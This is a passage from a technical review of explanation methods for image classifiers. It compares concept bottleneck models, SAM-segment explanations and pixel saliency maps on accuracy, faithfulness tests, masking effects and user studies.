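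| DCBM with SAM 2 | 77.9 | 52.1 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
| DCBM with Grounding DINO | 77.4 | 52.2 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| DCBM with Mask R-CNN | 77.8 | 52.1 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

DCBM scores about 6 points below the linear probe on ImageNet, and the gap is smaller on other datasets. The gap is much larger with a smaller network. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, DCBM scored 58.7% on ImageNet and the probe scored 73.3%. CLIP alone, which compares the image with the class names, scored 59.6%.

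Prasse and colleagues claim that DCBM has the best result of any concept bottleneck model on CUB, but few other models have a published CUB score with the largest network. On the two smaller networks, CDM, which takes its concepts from text, beat DCBM there by 2.8 and 7.7 points.

The choice of region finder made little difference to accuracy. Mask R-CNN, an older network that detects whole objects, did best on CUB, so there is no sign that SAM's finer segments make the classifier more accurate. The choice of region finder did change the explanations. For a photograph of a shower, the top concepts from Mask R-CNN and Grounding DINO both had "shower" as their closest word, but one looked like a shower and the other showed a door.

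### Transfer and localisation

Prasse and colleagues also tested their ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes in other styles, such as paintings, cartoons and embroidery. DCBM with Mask R-CNN had a higher error than *Discover-then-Name* on photographs (22.2% against 16.4%) but a lower one on ImageNet-R (44.6% against 55.2%). The comparison has no linear probe, so we cannot tell whether DCBM's concepts improve accuracy on new styles or those of *Discover-then-Name* reduce it.

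To test whether the concepts can be located, Prasse and colleagues placed each test image in a grid with three others and made Grad-CAM maps for its five most important concepts. On Places365, 65% of the highlighting fell on the right image, but on CUB only 34% did, compared with 25% by chance. They point out that different birds often have similar beaks, so a map can reasonably highlight several of the four images. Even a perfect score would not show that the map for "beak" highlights the beak, because the test only measures whether the highlighting falls on the right image.

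### SEG-MIL-CBM: a score for every segment

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built a classifier whose sum runs over places as well as concepts. They call it SEG-MIL-CBM. "MIL" stands for multiple-instance learning, in which a model learns from one label for a whole group of items, in this case the class of an image for all its segments. It works as follows:

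1. Start with a list of phrases, compiled in the same way as Oikarinen and colleagues' vocabulary. CLIP selects the 32 or 64 that best match the image.
2. Use Grounding DINO and SAM to find and outline these phrases in the image.
3. Discard masks that are very small or cover more than half the image, and merge those that overlap heavily. The published settings use 5 or 15 segments per image.
4. An image encoder converts each segment into features, and a linear layer converts the features into a score for every phrase on the list.
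5. A second linear layer converts the segment's concept scores into a score for each class.
6. A small network gives each segment an attention weight for each class. The weights for a class add up to 1, and the class score is the weighted sum over the segments.

Each concept here is a phrase, and each segment gets a score for it. Nobody has to label the concepts, because training moves the scores towards CLIP's estimates of how well each phrase fits the segment.

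If $z_i$ is the list of concept scores for segment $i$, the score of class $y$ is

$$\ell_y=\sum_i\alpha_{i,y}\,(w_y\cdot z_i+b_y)$$

where $\alpha_{i,y}$ is the attention weight, $w_y$ holds the class's weight for each concept and $b_y$ is a constant. Some versions also adjust for the size of the segment.

Take the class "waterbird" and two concepts, "long beak" with a weight of 2 and "water" with a weight of 1. For a photograph with three segments, and leaving out the constant, the score might split like this:

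| Segment | "Long beak" score | "Water" score | Segment's class score | Attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Body | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lake | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The total of 4.9 also splits by concept into 4.2 from "long beak" and 0.7 from "water". A user can see that the classifier relied mainly on the head and very little on the lake.

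However, the contributions do not show how the score would change without a segment. If the lake were missing from the list, the other two attention weights would grow to 0.67 and 0.33 to add up to 1 again. The total score would then rise to 5.0, even though the lake's contribution is positive.

### Accuracy and shortcuts

With a mid-sized CLIP network, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 78.5% on ImageNet, compared with 70.5% for the best version of DCBM and 80.2% for the linear probe. On Places365 and CUB it led DCBM by less than a percentage point. Eisenberg and colleagues first fine-tuned SEG-MIL-CBM's image encoder for a few epochs, whereas DCBM leaves CLIP's encoder unchanged, so the extra training may explain some of the lead on ImageNet.

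Their main interest was in classifiers that rely on the background. In the Waterbirds collection, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier can do well in training by recognising water. Eisenberg and colleagues also generated their own collection, Pawrious, in which 90% of the companion dogs in the training images stand in snow and 90% of the working dogs in a jungle. The telling figure is the accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of class and background that the classifier gets wrong most often:

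| Classifier | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, average | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 75.6 |
| GroupDRO | 96.0 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.7 |
| DFR | 94.2 | 92.9 | not given | not given |
| Oikarinen and colleagues' model | 81.8 | 54.6 | 94.7 | 46.7 |
| SALF-CBM | 78.9 | 65.1 | not given | not given |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7 | 72.0 | 97.7 | 87.4 |

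SEG-MIL-CBM has the best worst-group accuracy of the concept models, including SALF-CBM, which maps its concepts onto the image. GroupDRO and DFR, which do not use concepts, have much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but they rely on labels for the group each image belongs to. SEG-MIL-CBM did not train on group labels, though Eisenberg and colleagues used them to choose its settings on Waterbirds.

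The segments account for only part of the improvement. When the same classifier treated the whole image as one segment, it still reached 68.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 71.3% for the full version in that experiment. Giving all segments equal attention lowered accuracy to 66.5%. The background also still reduced accuracy. On 1,000 test images, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1% when the classifier's input was a single picture that kept only the area inside its segments and filled in the rest.

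On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage, SEG-MIL-CBM made fewer errors than Oikarinen and colleagues' model for 11 of the 15 kinds of damage and more errors for three, including snow and changes in brightness.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested faithfulness by setting the features of the top-ranked segments to zero and running the rest of the classifier again. On CUB, the highest-ranked segment alone was enough to keep the prediction for 90.5% of the images. A random segment was enough for 68.2%, probably because most segments show some part of the bird. Ranking the segments by attention alone gave nearly the same results, so this test provides little evidence about the concepts. In a separate test against CUB's human labels, the concepts scored 18.4 out of 100 for how well they ranked the attributes present in each image, compared with 11.2 for a random ranking, so the concept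 names are better than chance but not individually reliable.

### A system for skin diseases

*Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (Hu et al., 2024) uses Grounding DINO and SAM in a similar way on photographs of skin. The prompts are the word "lesion" and the names of body parts, and the diagnostic model uses the resulting regions as local visual concepts. Hu and colleagues argue that the background in these photographs is often too complicated for a network that learns only from whole images and disease labels.

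The regions let a doctor check whether the model used the lesion or the surrounding skin. But the concept "lesion" is too broad to show whether the border was irregular or the colour uneven, which a doctor would want to know. Hu and colleagues describe the regions as extra information, so the model may also use the whole photograph. If it does, the regions cannot account for the entire diagnosis, whereas in a strict bottleneck they would.

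### A new classifier in place of the old one

The exact sum describes only the classifier that produced it. If a hospital already uses a ResNet50, training DCBM on the same images won't explain the ResNet50's predictions. The hospital would have to replace its classifier with DCBM, and might lose some accuracy. Prasse and colleagues suggest extending DCBM to existing models by learning a mapping from their features to concepts, but that would again be a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful to the model.

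The sum also doesn't explain how the network arrived at its concept scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied post-hoc methods to the scores of concept bottleneck models and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Sinha and Zhang describe a later study in which researchers hid the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still gave the concept a score. SEG-MIL-CBM is less prone to this problem because it scores each segment separately, but in the example above, the bird's body still had a score of 1 for "water".

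### Leakage

Suppose two species of gull both have yellow beaks, but the score for "yellow beak" is always 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. The class predictor can tell the species apart by this difference, and the explanation will credit the colour of the beak, which is the same in both. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

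$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The predicted concept $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. Leakage also undermines corrections by users, since a doctor who changes one score may unknowingly overwrite other information.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares this excess for four kinds of concept bottleneck model. It was 0.052 for the standard model and 0.108 for ProbCBM, which treats concepts as probabilities. ECBM scored only 0.002 even though it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score does not prove that a model relies on its concepts. The measure also requires the true concept values, which do not exist for DCBM's clusters.

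A more basic problem affects models in which both stages are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

$$W_f\,(W_c\,e(x))=(W_fW_c)\,e(x)$$

Training can therefore find the same classifier as a linear probe, whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with terms from Roman law and with random strings of letters, and the linear models still scored over 85% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

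They did not test DCBM in these experiments, but its concept scores and its class predictor are both linear. If its 2,048 cluster centres span all the directions in CLIP's vectors, 2,048 arbitrary vectors would allow the same predictions, apart from the effect of the penalty on large weights. A result from Prasse and colleagues is consistent with this. When they removed all concepts similar to "stone" from the bird classifier and retrained it, "stone" disappeared from the explanations and accuracy stayed at 81.8%. They present this as a successful correction, but accuracy would also stay the same if the remaining concepts carried the information about stones.

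SEG-MIL-CBM also has two linear layers in a row. When Eisenberg and colleagues trained it without tying the concept scores to CLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds did not fall. The classifier can evidently perform well without meaningful concepts.

Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear function inside the first stage so that the two stages no longer collapse into one. With this change, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy on the 100 classes by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so even nonsense concepts carry a good deal of information about the class. They also propose checking a list of concepts before training by measuring how evenly each image's scores spread over its 100 strongest concepts. The result was 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61 for a perfectly even spread, and 3.66 for relevant concepts. On CUB the gap was much smaller,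 with 4.55 for random strings and 4.31 for relevant concepts.

The nonlinear model is less accurate than a linear probe (82.3% versus 91.3%). Tapli and colleagues raised its accuracy to 85.5% by training it to imitate the probe's outputs. They acknowledge that this training could bring class information back into the concept scores.

Other remedies change what information the scores can carry. Rounding them to 0 or 1 would make the two gulls' beaks identical. But Sinha and Zhang cite an early study that found more leakage with binary concepts than with graded ones. Rounding cannot add information to a score, so any such increase must come from the way training adapts to the restriction. Another approach gives the class predictor a second, unnamed input, so that the concepts need not contain all the information it uses. But then part of the prediction has no explanation, and *In Defense of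 Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts such side channels as a source of leakage. SEG-MIL-CBM has a small side channel, because its attention weights depend on a segment's features rather than its concept scores. A version that calculated attention from the concept scores was just as accurate, so this channel can be removed without losing accuracy.

The same early study found substantial leakage when the two stages are trained together, as they are in SEG-MIL-CBM. Koh and colleagues had already proposed training the class predictor separately on the true concept values, which prevents it from learning to use small differences between predicted scores. But this requires the concept labels that DCBM and SEG-MIL-CBM were designed to avoid.

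## Segments against pixel heat maps: precision, faithfulness and intelligibility

Anyone who wants to keep an existing classifier has to choose between a saliency map and a post-hoc method that scores segments. Placed side by side, the segments usually look better. A SAM mask follows the outline of a dog closely, while Grad-CAM lays a blurred patch somewhere over it. It is tempting to call the segment more precise, but "precise" can mean three things:

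- sharp borders: the highlighted region has a clear outline;
- correct location: the highlighted pixels are the ones the classifier used;
- correct credit: the region's score matches its effect on the output.

An explanation can have one of these properties and lack the others.

### Where the border comes from

SAM draws the segment outlines without running the classifier, so two classifiers that rely on different evidence get the same outlines for the same photograph. Because only the segments' scores depend on the classifier, a sharp outline is not evidence about it.

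Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise trucks partly by a photographer's watermark. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the watermark covers 200 of the 20,000 pixels of a plain wall. The classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.20 without the watermark. SAM outlines the wall but misses the watermark, which is quite likely because SAM finds fewer than half of small objects. Even if SAM found it, DSEG-LIME would discard a segment of 200 pixels.

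Hiding the wall also hides the watermark, so the wall gets a score of 0.70. The segment's border is perfect, and the score is correct for the region as a whole. But 99% of the highlighted pixels had no effect, and a reader will conclude that the classifier recognises trucks by walls. A Grad-CAM map for a ResNet50 has cells of 32 by 32 pixels, each about 2% of the image. If the map peaked on the right cell, it would locate the watermark much better than the segment does, though its border would be less accurate.

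Dividing the score by the area does not solve the problem. A tyre of 1,000 pixels with an effect of 0.05 would score 0.00005 per pixel, compared with 0.000035 for the wall, whose total effect is 0.70. The tyre would then rank first, although the watermark has 14 times the effect. A better check is to cut the wall into a grid of 16 pieces and hide each in turn. This takes 16 runs of the classifier, and one piece would account for nearly the whole drop.

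A colour cast is harder to find because no segment corresponds to it. Suppose a yellow tint over the whole photograph raises the probability of a class by 0.50, and each part of the image contributes in proportion to its area. If the sky covers 50% of the picture, a field 30% and a barn 20%, they receive credit of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The explanation then ranks the sky first, although the sky's content is irrelevant. Finer segmentation would not help. A pixel map cannot identify the tint either, but uniform heat over the whole picture might make a reader suspicious. To test for a tint, the user can correct the colours of the entire image and run the classifier again.

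There are also cases where the pixel map is the one that misleads. Suppose a classifier relies on a dog of 15,000 pixels, and a gradient map gives each of these pixels a true score of 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A viewer sees speckle, because the noise in any single pixel is ten times the signal. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its standard deviation in the average over the whole dog is only

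$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{15{,}000}}\approx 0.08$$

The average score of 1 is about 12 times that, so the dog stands out clearly from a patch of grass with a true score of 0. Averaging over the segment combines credit that is scattered across pixels in the pixel map. This only works if the scores keep their signs. The map of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values, so its noise adds up instead of cancelling. The idea is also older than SAM. Knab and colleagues cite *XRAI*, a region-based version of integrated gradients from 2019.

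### Overlap with the object

Researchers often test location by comparing an explanation with a hand-drawn outline of the object. *ConEx* includes such a test on ImageNet-Segmentation, a collection of ImageNet photographs with object masks. The table sets the average overlap (IoU) for a ResNet50 beside the insertion scores of the same methods on ImageNet:

| Method | Overlap with the object | Insertion |
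|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.52 | 53.96 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 54.81 |
| Score-CAM | 0.63 | 56.92 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.69 | 56.31 |
| IIA | 0.75 | 58.03 |
| ConEx | 0.76 | 59.11 |

ConEx has the highest overlap on this network and two others, although it leads IIA, a pixel method, by only 0.01 here. ConEx has an advantage in this test because it selects its concepts partly by how well they cover the object.

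The paper acknowledges that a high overlap does not guarantee a better explanation, and a faithful map would score badly on overlap if the classifier relied on the background. Still, the overlap and insertion scores rank the methods almost identically. This may be because the network mostly relies on the object in ImageNet photographs, or because the insertion test gives higher scores to maps that reveal a whole object early, whatever the classifier would normally use. The figures cannot distinguish between these two reasons, so the overlap provides little independent support for the insertion scores.

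### How region size changes the score

Insertion and deletion scores are areas under a curve, and the area depends on what the horizontal axis counts. Take an image with ten segments, one of which is the object. The object covers 30% of the pixels. Revealing it first lifts the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, where it stays while the other nine segments appear. If the axis counts segments, the object takes up a tenth of it, and the area by trapezoids is

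$$0.1\cdot\frac{0.05+0.90}{2}+0.9\cdot 0.90\approx 0.86$$

If the axis counts pixels, the object takes up three tenths:

$$0.3\cdot\frac{0.05+0.90}{2}+0.7\cdot 0.90\approx 0.77$$

The image, the classifier and the ranking are the same in both cases.

Suppose a rival method divides the image into ten superpixels of equal size, three of which make up the object. It ranks those three first, and the probability rises to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 as they appear. The area under its curve is 0.77 whether the axis counts segments or pixels. Both methods have picked out the same pixels, yet SAM's single large segment leads by 9 points on the segment axis and by only half a point on the pixel axis. For comparison, EAC's lead over LIME on ImageNet was 6.8 points.

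The pixel axis has its own bias, toward small regions. If the dog's head covers 5% of the image and is enough to raise the probability to 0.90, a heat map that starts with the head scores 0.88, while a method that can only reveal the whole dog scores 0.77. The difference is justified here because the heat map locates the sufficient evidence more narrowly.

The published evaluations differ in both the axis and the regions:

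| Evaluation | Regions of the method | Regions of its rivals | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | SAM's segments | Superpixels | Not stated in the paper |
| DSEG-LIME | SAM's segments | Superpixels, in similar numbers | Apparently the number of regions removed |
| HU-MCD | SAM's segments | Superpixels (ACE), grid cells (MCD) | Share of pixels hidden |
| ConEx against saliency maps | A pixel map built from concepts | Pixel maps | Not stated, but the paper cites the RISE test, which counts pixels |

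Sun and colleagues describe revealing and hiding concepts one after another, which would fit an axis that counts segments, but they do not define the axis. Because the methods compared with EAC had to rank superpixels, the experiment is a fair test of EAC as a whole only if the axis counted pixels, and it provides little evidence about ordinary heat maps.

The area under a curve of probabilities cannot exceed 1 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. In their tests of DSEG-LIME, Knab and colleagues report areas of up to 1.61 for EfficientNetB4 and 1.76 for the vision transformer, so their axis probably counts each removed region as one unit. EAC's score of 0.01 in the same test is then hard to explain. Under the trapezoidal rule, the first removal alone adds at least half the starting probability to the area, which should be far more than 0.01 for most images. Knab and colleagues may have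 computed EAC's area differently, so the score should not count as evidence that EAC has a large lead.

The DSEG-LIME experiment is still the clearest test of SAM's segments against superpixels, because LIME scored both. Knab and colleagues matched the number of regions but not the size of the explanations. By their compactness measure, DSEG-LIME's explanations were larger than SLIC's by 13% on EfficientNetB4, 29% on the ResNet-101, 33% on the vision transformer and 21% on ConvNext. Size does not seem to explain all of DSEG-LIME's advantage, though, because its lead on the deletion check was biggest on EfficientNetB4, where the difference in size was smallest.

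Grobrügge and colleagues largely avoided the problem by plotting accuracy against hidden pixels. To keep the averages meaningful, they hid only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, so their curves do not test rare concepts. ACE and MCD were each run with their own regions and scoring, so the curves compare whole methods.

ConEx offers the fairest comparison with heat maps, since every method in it produces a pixel map. However, ConEx uses segments only to build its concept vectors, and the final map has the coarse resolution of the network's last layer. None of these four evaluations compares SAM's segments with an ordinary pixel map under the same scoring. An easy way to do so would be to average one saliency map over SAM's segments, over superpixels and over random regions of the same sizes, and compare all three results with the original map on a pixel axis.

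### What masking does to the classifier

Every score based on hiding regions also depends on what replaces them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Pixels cannot be removed from a photograph, and blacking them out can push a convolutional network towards unrelated classes. The network's output then changes because of the black areas as well as the missing content, which distorts explanations such as LIME's. Grobrügge and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that vision transformers are less affected, partly because they can leave patches out.

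Leaving out patches is a more natural way of removing content, but it makes segments less precise. A transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels has to keep or drop each patch as a whole, so the sharp border of a SAM mask becomes jagged along the patch edges.

For other networks, the choice of fill can favour one kind of region. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels: six fixed colours, a random colour for each superpixel, and the superpixel's own average colour. The average colour hid the least from the classifier, and it hid even less when the image had more superpixels, because smaller regions are more uniform. Filling a patch of white fur with its average colour changes its appearance little, while filling a whole dog with a single colour hides its eyes, nose and coat.

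When computing the scores in their DSEG-LIME study, Knab and colleagues filled each hidden region with its average colour. SAM's segments often contain several colours, so this fill probably removed more detail from them than from the superpixels. LIME may therefore have had a weaker signal to learn from with superpixels, regardless of how well they matched the classifier's evidence. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that the fill can bias their preservation and deletion tests and suggest that a generative model could supply more neutral replacements.

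Realistic replacements have a weakness too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, which extends the surrounding image into the gap and avoids visible artefacts. Grobrügge and colleagues warn that such methods can restore the information that was supposed to be missing. If the inpainting method fills in a new wheel where the old one was, the classifier's output barely changes and the wheel appears unimportant.

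The deletion score depends on the pattern of hidden pixels as well as the fill. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined pixel flipping, another name for the deletion test, and included random masks for comparison. The output fell both because the hidden pixels carried information and because the mask left isolated pixels of a kind that photographs do not contain. A scattered saliency map can therefore score well on deletion by breaking up the picture. The same map is at a disadvantage on insertion, because the scattered pixels it reveals rarely form anything recognisable.

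The scores in *ConEx* fit this account. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, integrated gradients, which scores individual pixels, had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (11.54 against 12.74) but a worse insertion score (49.12 against 54.81). The same pattern held in all nine combinations of dataset and network. In the pixel-flipping curves of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, the curve for integrated gradients also fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off. That review attributes the fall to adversarial examples, images with small changes that confuse a network. A fast drop can therefore mean that the map highlighted pixels whose alteration confuses the network, even if a person would see nothing important missing from the altered image.

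Segments are less likely to exploit such weak spots because they are connected and usually large. They have the opposite problem, because the outline of the hidden area can still reveal what the object is.

*ConEx* tested whether its results depend on the fill used to hide concepts and to run the insertion and deletion tests. The paper tried a black fill, two kinds of noise, blur and random patches of training images. ConEx stayed ahead with each, and the differences between methods varied by less than 2%, which suggests that the general ranking doesn't depend much on the fill. But ConEx led IIA on ImageNet by only about 1 point, so a variation of that size could matter for the top two places.

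### One score for many kinds of masking

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) systematically compared 40 ways of hiding image regions, with fills ranging from an average colour to inpainting by a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. According to Knab and colleagues, the study also looked at segmentation with SAM, and different strategies led to different explanations.

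Blücher and colleagues found that tests that fill hidden regions differently can rank the same explanation methods in contradictory orders. The order of removal adds to the disagreement, since some researchers hide the most important regions first and others the least important. Blücher and colleagues compared the fills by measuring how far the masked images fall outside the range of inputs the classifier can handle. Fills that were similar on this measure gave consistent rankings. They also found that each order of removal tends to be informative under conditions where the other is not.

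Their solution is to run both orders and subtract one area from the other:

$$\text{symmetric relevance gain}=A_{\text{least important first}}-A_{\text{most important first}}$$

Suppose the areas are 0.75 and 0.20, which gives a gain of 0.55. A harsher fill that damages every masked image might lower them to 0.65 and 0.10. The deletion score alone would look better because it fell from 0.20 to 0.10, but the gain would still be 0.55. Real fills do not shift both curves by exactly the same amount, but the combined score gave consistent rankings across the 40 strategies.

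Pihlgren and Främling used this kind of difference when they compared regions and scoring formulas, so their result depends less on the fill than a plain deletion score does. EAC, DSEG-LIME, HU-MCD and ConEx all report insertion or deletion in one direction only. Running the reverse order as well would double the computation and show how much of each method's lead depends on the fill. It would not correct for region size, which would still require an axis measured in pixels.

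### Randomising the classifier

An explanation of a classifier should change if the classifier changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second experiment, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels.

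Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, produced nearly the same picture even when the upper layers were random. So did its combination with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues also noted that some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which depends on neither the network nor its training.

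Grobrügge and colleagues cite this study as showing that saliency maps are independent of the model and the data. That is too broad, because the finding applies only to some methods, and Grad-CAM is not one of them. The comparison with an edge detector also raises a problem for segment methods, since SAM's outlines are just as independent of the classifier and look far more convincing than edges.

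Later work has questioned how much the test can prove. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds the results. For example, if an image shows one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that strongly active channels in the lower layers are likely to keep dominating the output after the layers above them are randomized, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps pass the test easily. The test can raise doubts about a method, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

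Researchers have tried only a variant of this test on segment methods. Knab and colleagues randomised the classifier's parameters and counted the images for which the prediction changed when they fed the explanation back to the network. DSEG-LIME had a slightly higher count than the superpixel versions on EfficientNetB4. On ConvNext it scored 92 out of 100, against at most 83 for the superpixel versions, and on the vision transformer it scored 84, against 86 to 89. In a smaller test on 50 images, EAC and DSEG-LIME both scored 45.

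Knab and colleagues conclude that the segmentation does not bias the explanations, but their count is poorly suited to show this. A network with random weights will often predict another class whatever region it receives, so the count can be high even if the explanation has not changed. Adebayo and colleagues instead compared the maps themselves.

A closer equivalent would keep the segments fixed and correlate their scores before and after randomisation. EAC and DSEG-LIME would probably do reasonably well, since both calculate their scores from the classifier's outputs. But hiding a large segment changes more of the input than hiding a small one, so it may have more effect even on an untrained network. If large segments scored highest both times, the explanation could show the same neatly outlined dog for a trained network and a random one.

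Grobrügge and colleagues do not report a randomisation test for HU-MCD, and *ConEx* does not report one for its maps. It would be worth repeating HU-MCD's matching study with a network that has random weights. Such a network still responds differently to different colours and textures, so its clusters of SAM segments might also be recognisable. Comparing the two results would show how much of HU-MCD's success comes from the classifier and how much from the segmenter.

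### Liking, recognising and predicting

In the user studies of segment methods, participants chose or ranked the explanations they liked best (EAC and DSEG-LIME) or matched a highlighted region to a concept (HU-MCD and ConEx). Neither task requires knowing what the classifier will do.

Grobrügge and colleagues call the share of correct matches "prediction accuracy", and both they and *ConEx* trace their design to task prediction. These names can obscure the fact that someone could match every region correctly and still not know whether the classifier would recognise a frog without the hand that holds it.

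*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. Its 1,150 participants first studied images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's output on new images. If an explanation conveys how the classifier works, people who saw it should do better than people who saw only the images and predictions.

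The experiment covered three situations. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In another, a classifier identified leaves by features unfamiliar to most people. In the third, participants had to understand why an ImageNet classifier made certain mistakes. Saliency maps helped in the first two, some methods much more than others, but not in the third. The maps' scores on standard faithfulness tests were also a poor guide to how much they helped, so a gain of a few points on insertion does not show that a method will be more useful.

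The same test allows a direct comparison between heat maps and concepts. When Fel and colleagues introduced CRAFT, they tested its concept explanations in the three situations and found a significant improvement in two. This is better evidence for concepts than any preference study, because participants had to use what they had learned. The result supports showing people a pattern that recurs across images, but it is not evidence for SAM's outlines, since CRAFT shows its concepts as rectangular crops and coarse heat maps.

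In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) studied a different use of explanations. Nearly 1,000 participants used them to judge whether a prediction was correct, or to choose the correct prediction from several. The explanations came from two heat-map methods, one of which was Grad-CAM, and from two classifiers that justify a prediction by matching parts of the image to parts of training images. The explanations made people trust the predictions, including wrong ones, and were not distinct enough to help them tell right from wrong. The part-matching classifiers had this problem too, although their explanations are closer to concept explanations than heat maps are.

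Grobrügge and colleagues argue that explanations of single images are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits one's expectations. Their argument is about saliency maps, but it applies equally to EAC and DSEG-LIME. A person who expects a classifier to recognise a dog from the animal itself will readily accept a clean outline of the dog. A blurred map that also covers some of the grass leaves more room for doubt, which is sometimes justified.

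The studies of HU-MCD in 2025 and ConEx in 2026 compared concept methods with each other, not with an ordinary saliency map, but they contain one indirect comparison of segments with heat maps. MCD displays its concepts as enlarged grids, much like heat maps, while HU-MCD displays them as SAM's segments. People matched HU-MCD's regions correctly more than twice as often as MCD's. The two methods also form their clusters differently, so the outlines may account for only part of the gap.

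A test of segments modelled on Colin and colleagues' work would need a classifier with a known shortcut, such as the watermark on the wall. One group would see a pixel map, another would see SAM's segments with scores from the same map, and a third would see only the predictions. All three would then say what the classifier predicts once the watermark is removed. The group shown segments could well do worst, despite having the neatest pictures, because the wall would be highlighted rather than the watermark.

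### What each form shows, misses and costs

The costs in the table are those of the published experiments. They depend on the network and the hardware.

| Form of explanation | Shows | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | The pixels to which the class score is most sensitive | What the pixels depict; the effect of larger changes | One backward pass; access to the network |
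| Grad-CAM | The rough area that supports a class | Borders, and details smaller than a grid cell | One backward pass to the last convolutional layer; access to the network |
| Masking map (RISE) | The areas whose visibility raises the output | Fine details; it can also mistake the effect of the mask for the effect of the content | 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the classifier per image |
| Scored segments of one image (EAC, DSEG-LIME) | Which outlined objects or parts affect one prediction | Evidence without a segment of its own, such as a watermark or a tint; whether the finding holds for other images | About 4 to 29 seconds per image for DSEG-LIME, usually 3 to 5 minutes for EAC |
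| Shared segment concepts (HU-MCD) | Visual elements that recur in a class, and their relevance to its score | Rare concepts; effects that depend on several segments together | Segmenting 400 images per class and running the classifier on several thousand segments |
| Named concepts (ConEx) | A phrase, a rough location and a weight for each concept | Anything the language model does not propose or the segmenter does not find | A language model, a text-guided segmenter and 200 example segments per concept; slower than Grad-CAM |
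| Concept bottleneck (DCBM, SEG-MIL-CBM) | The exact contribution of each concept score to the model's own prediction | How the concept scores arise; anything about an existing classifier | Training a new classifier, often with some loss of accuracy |
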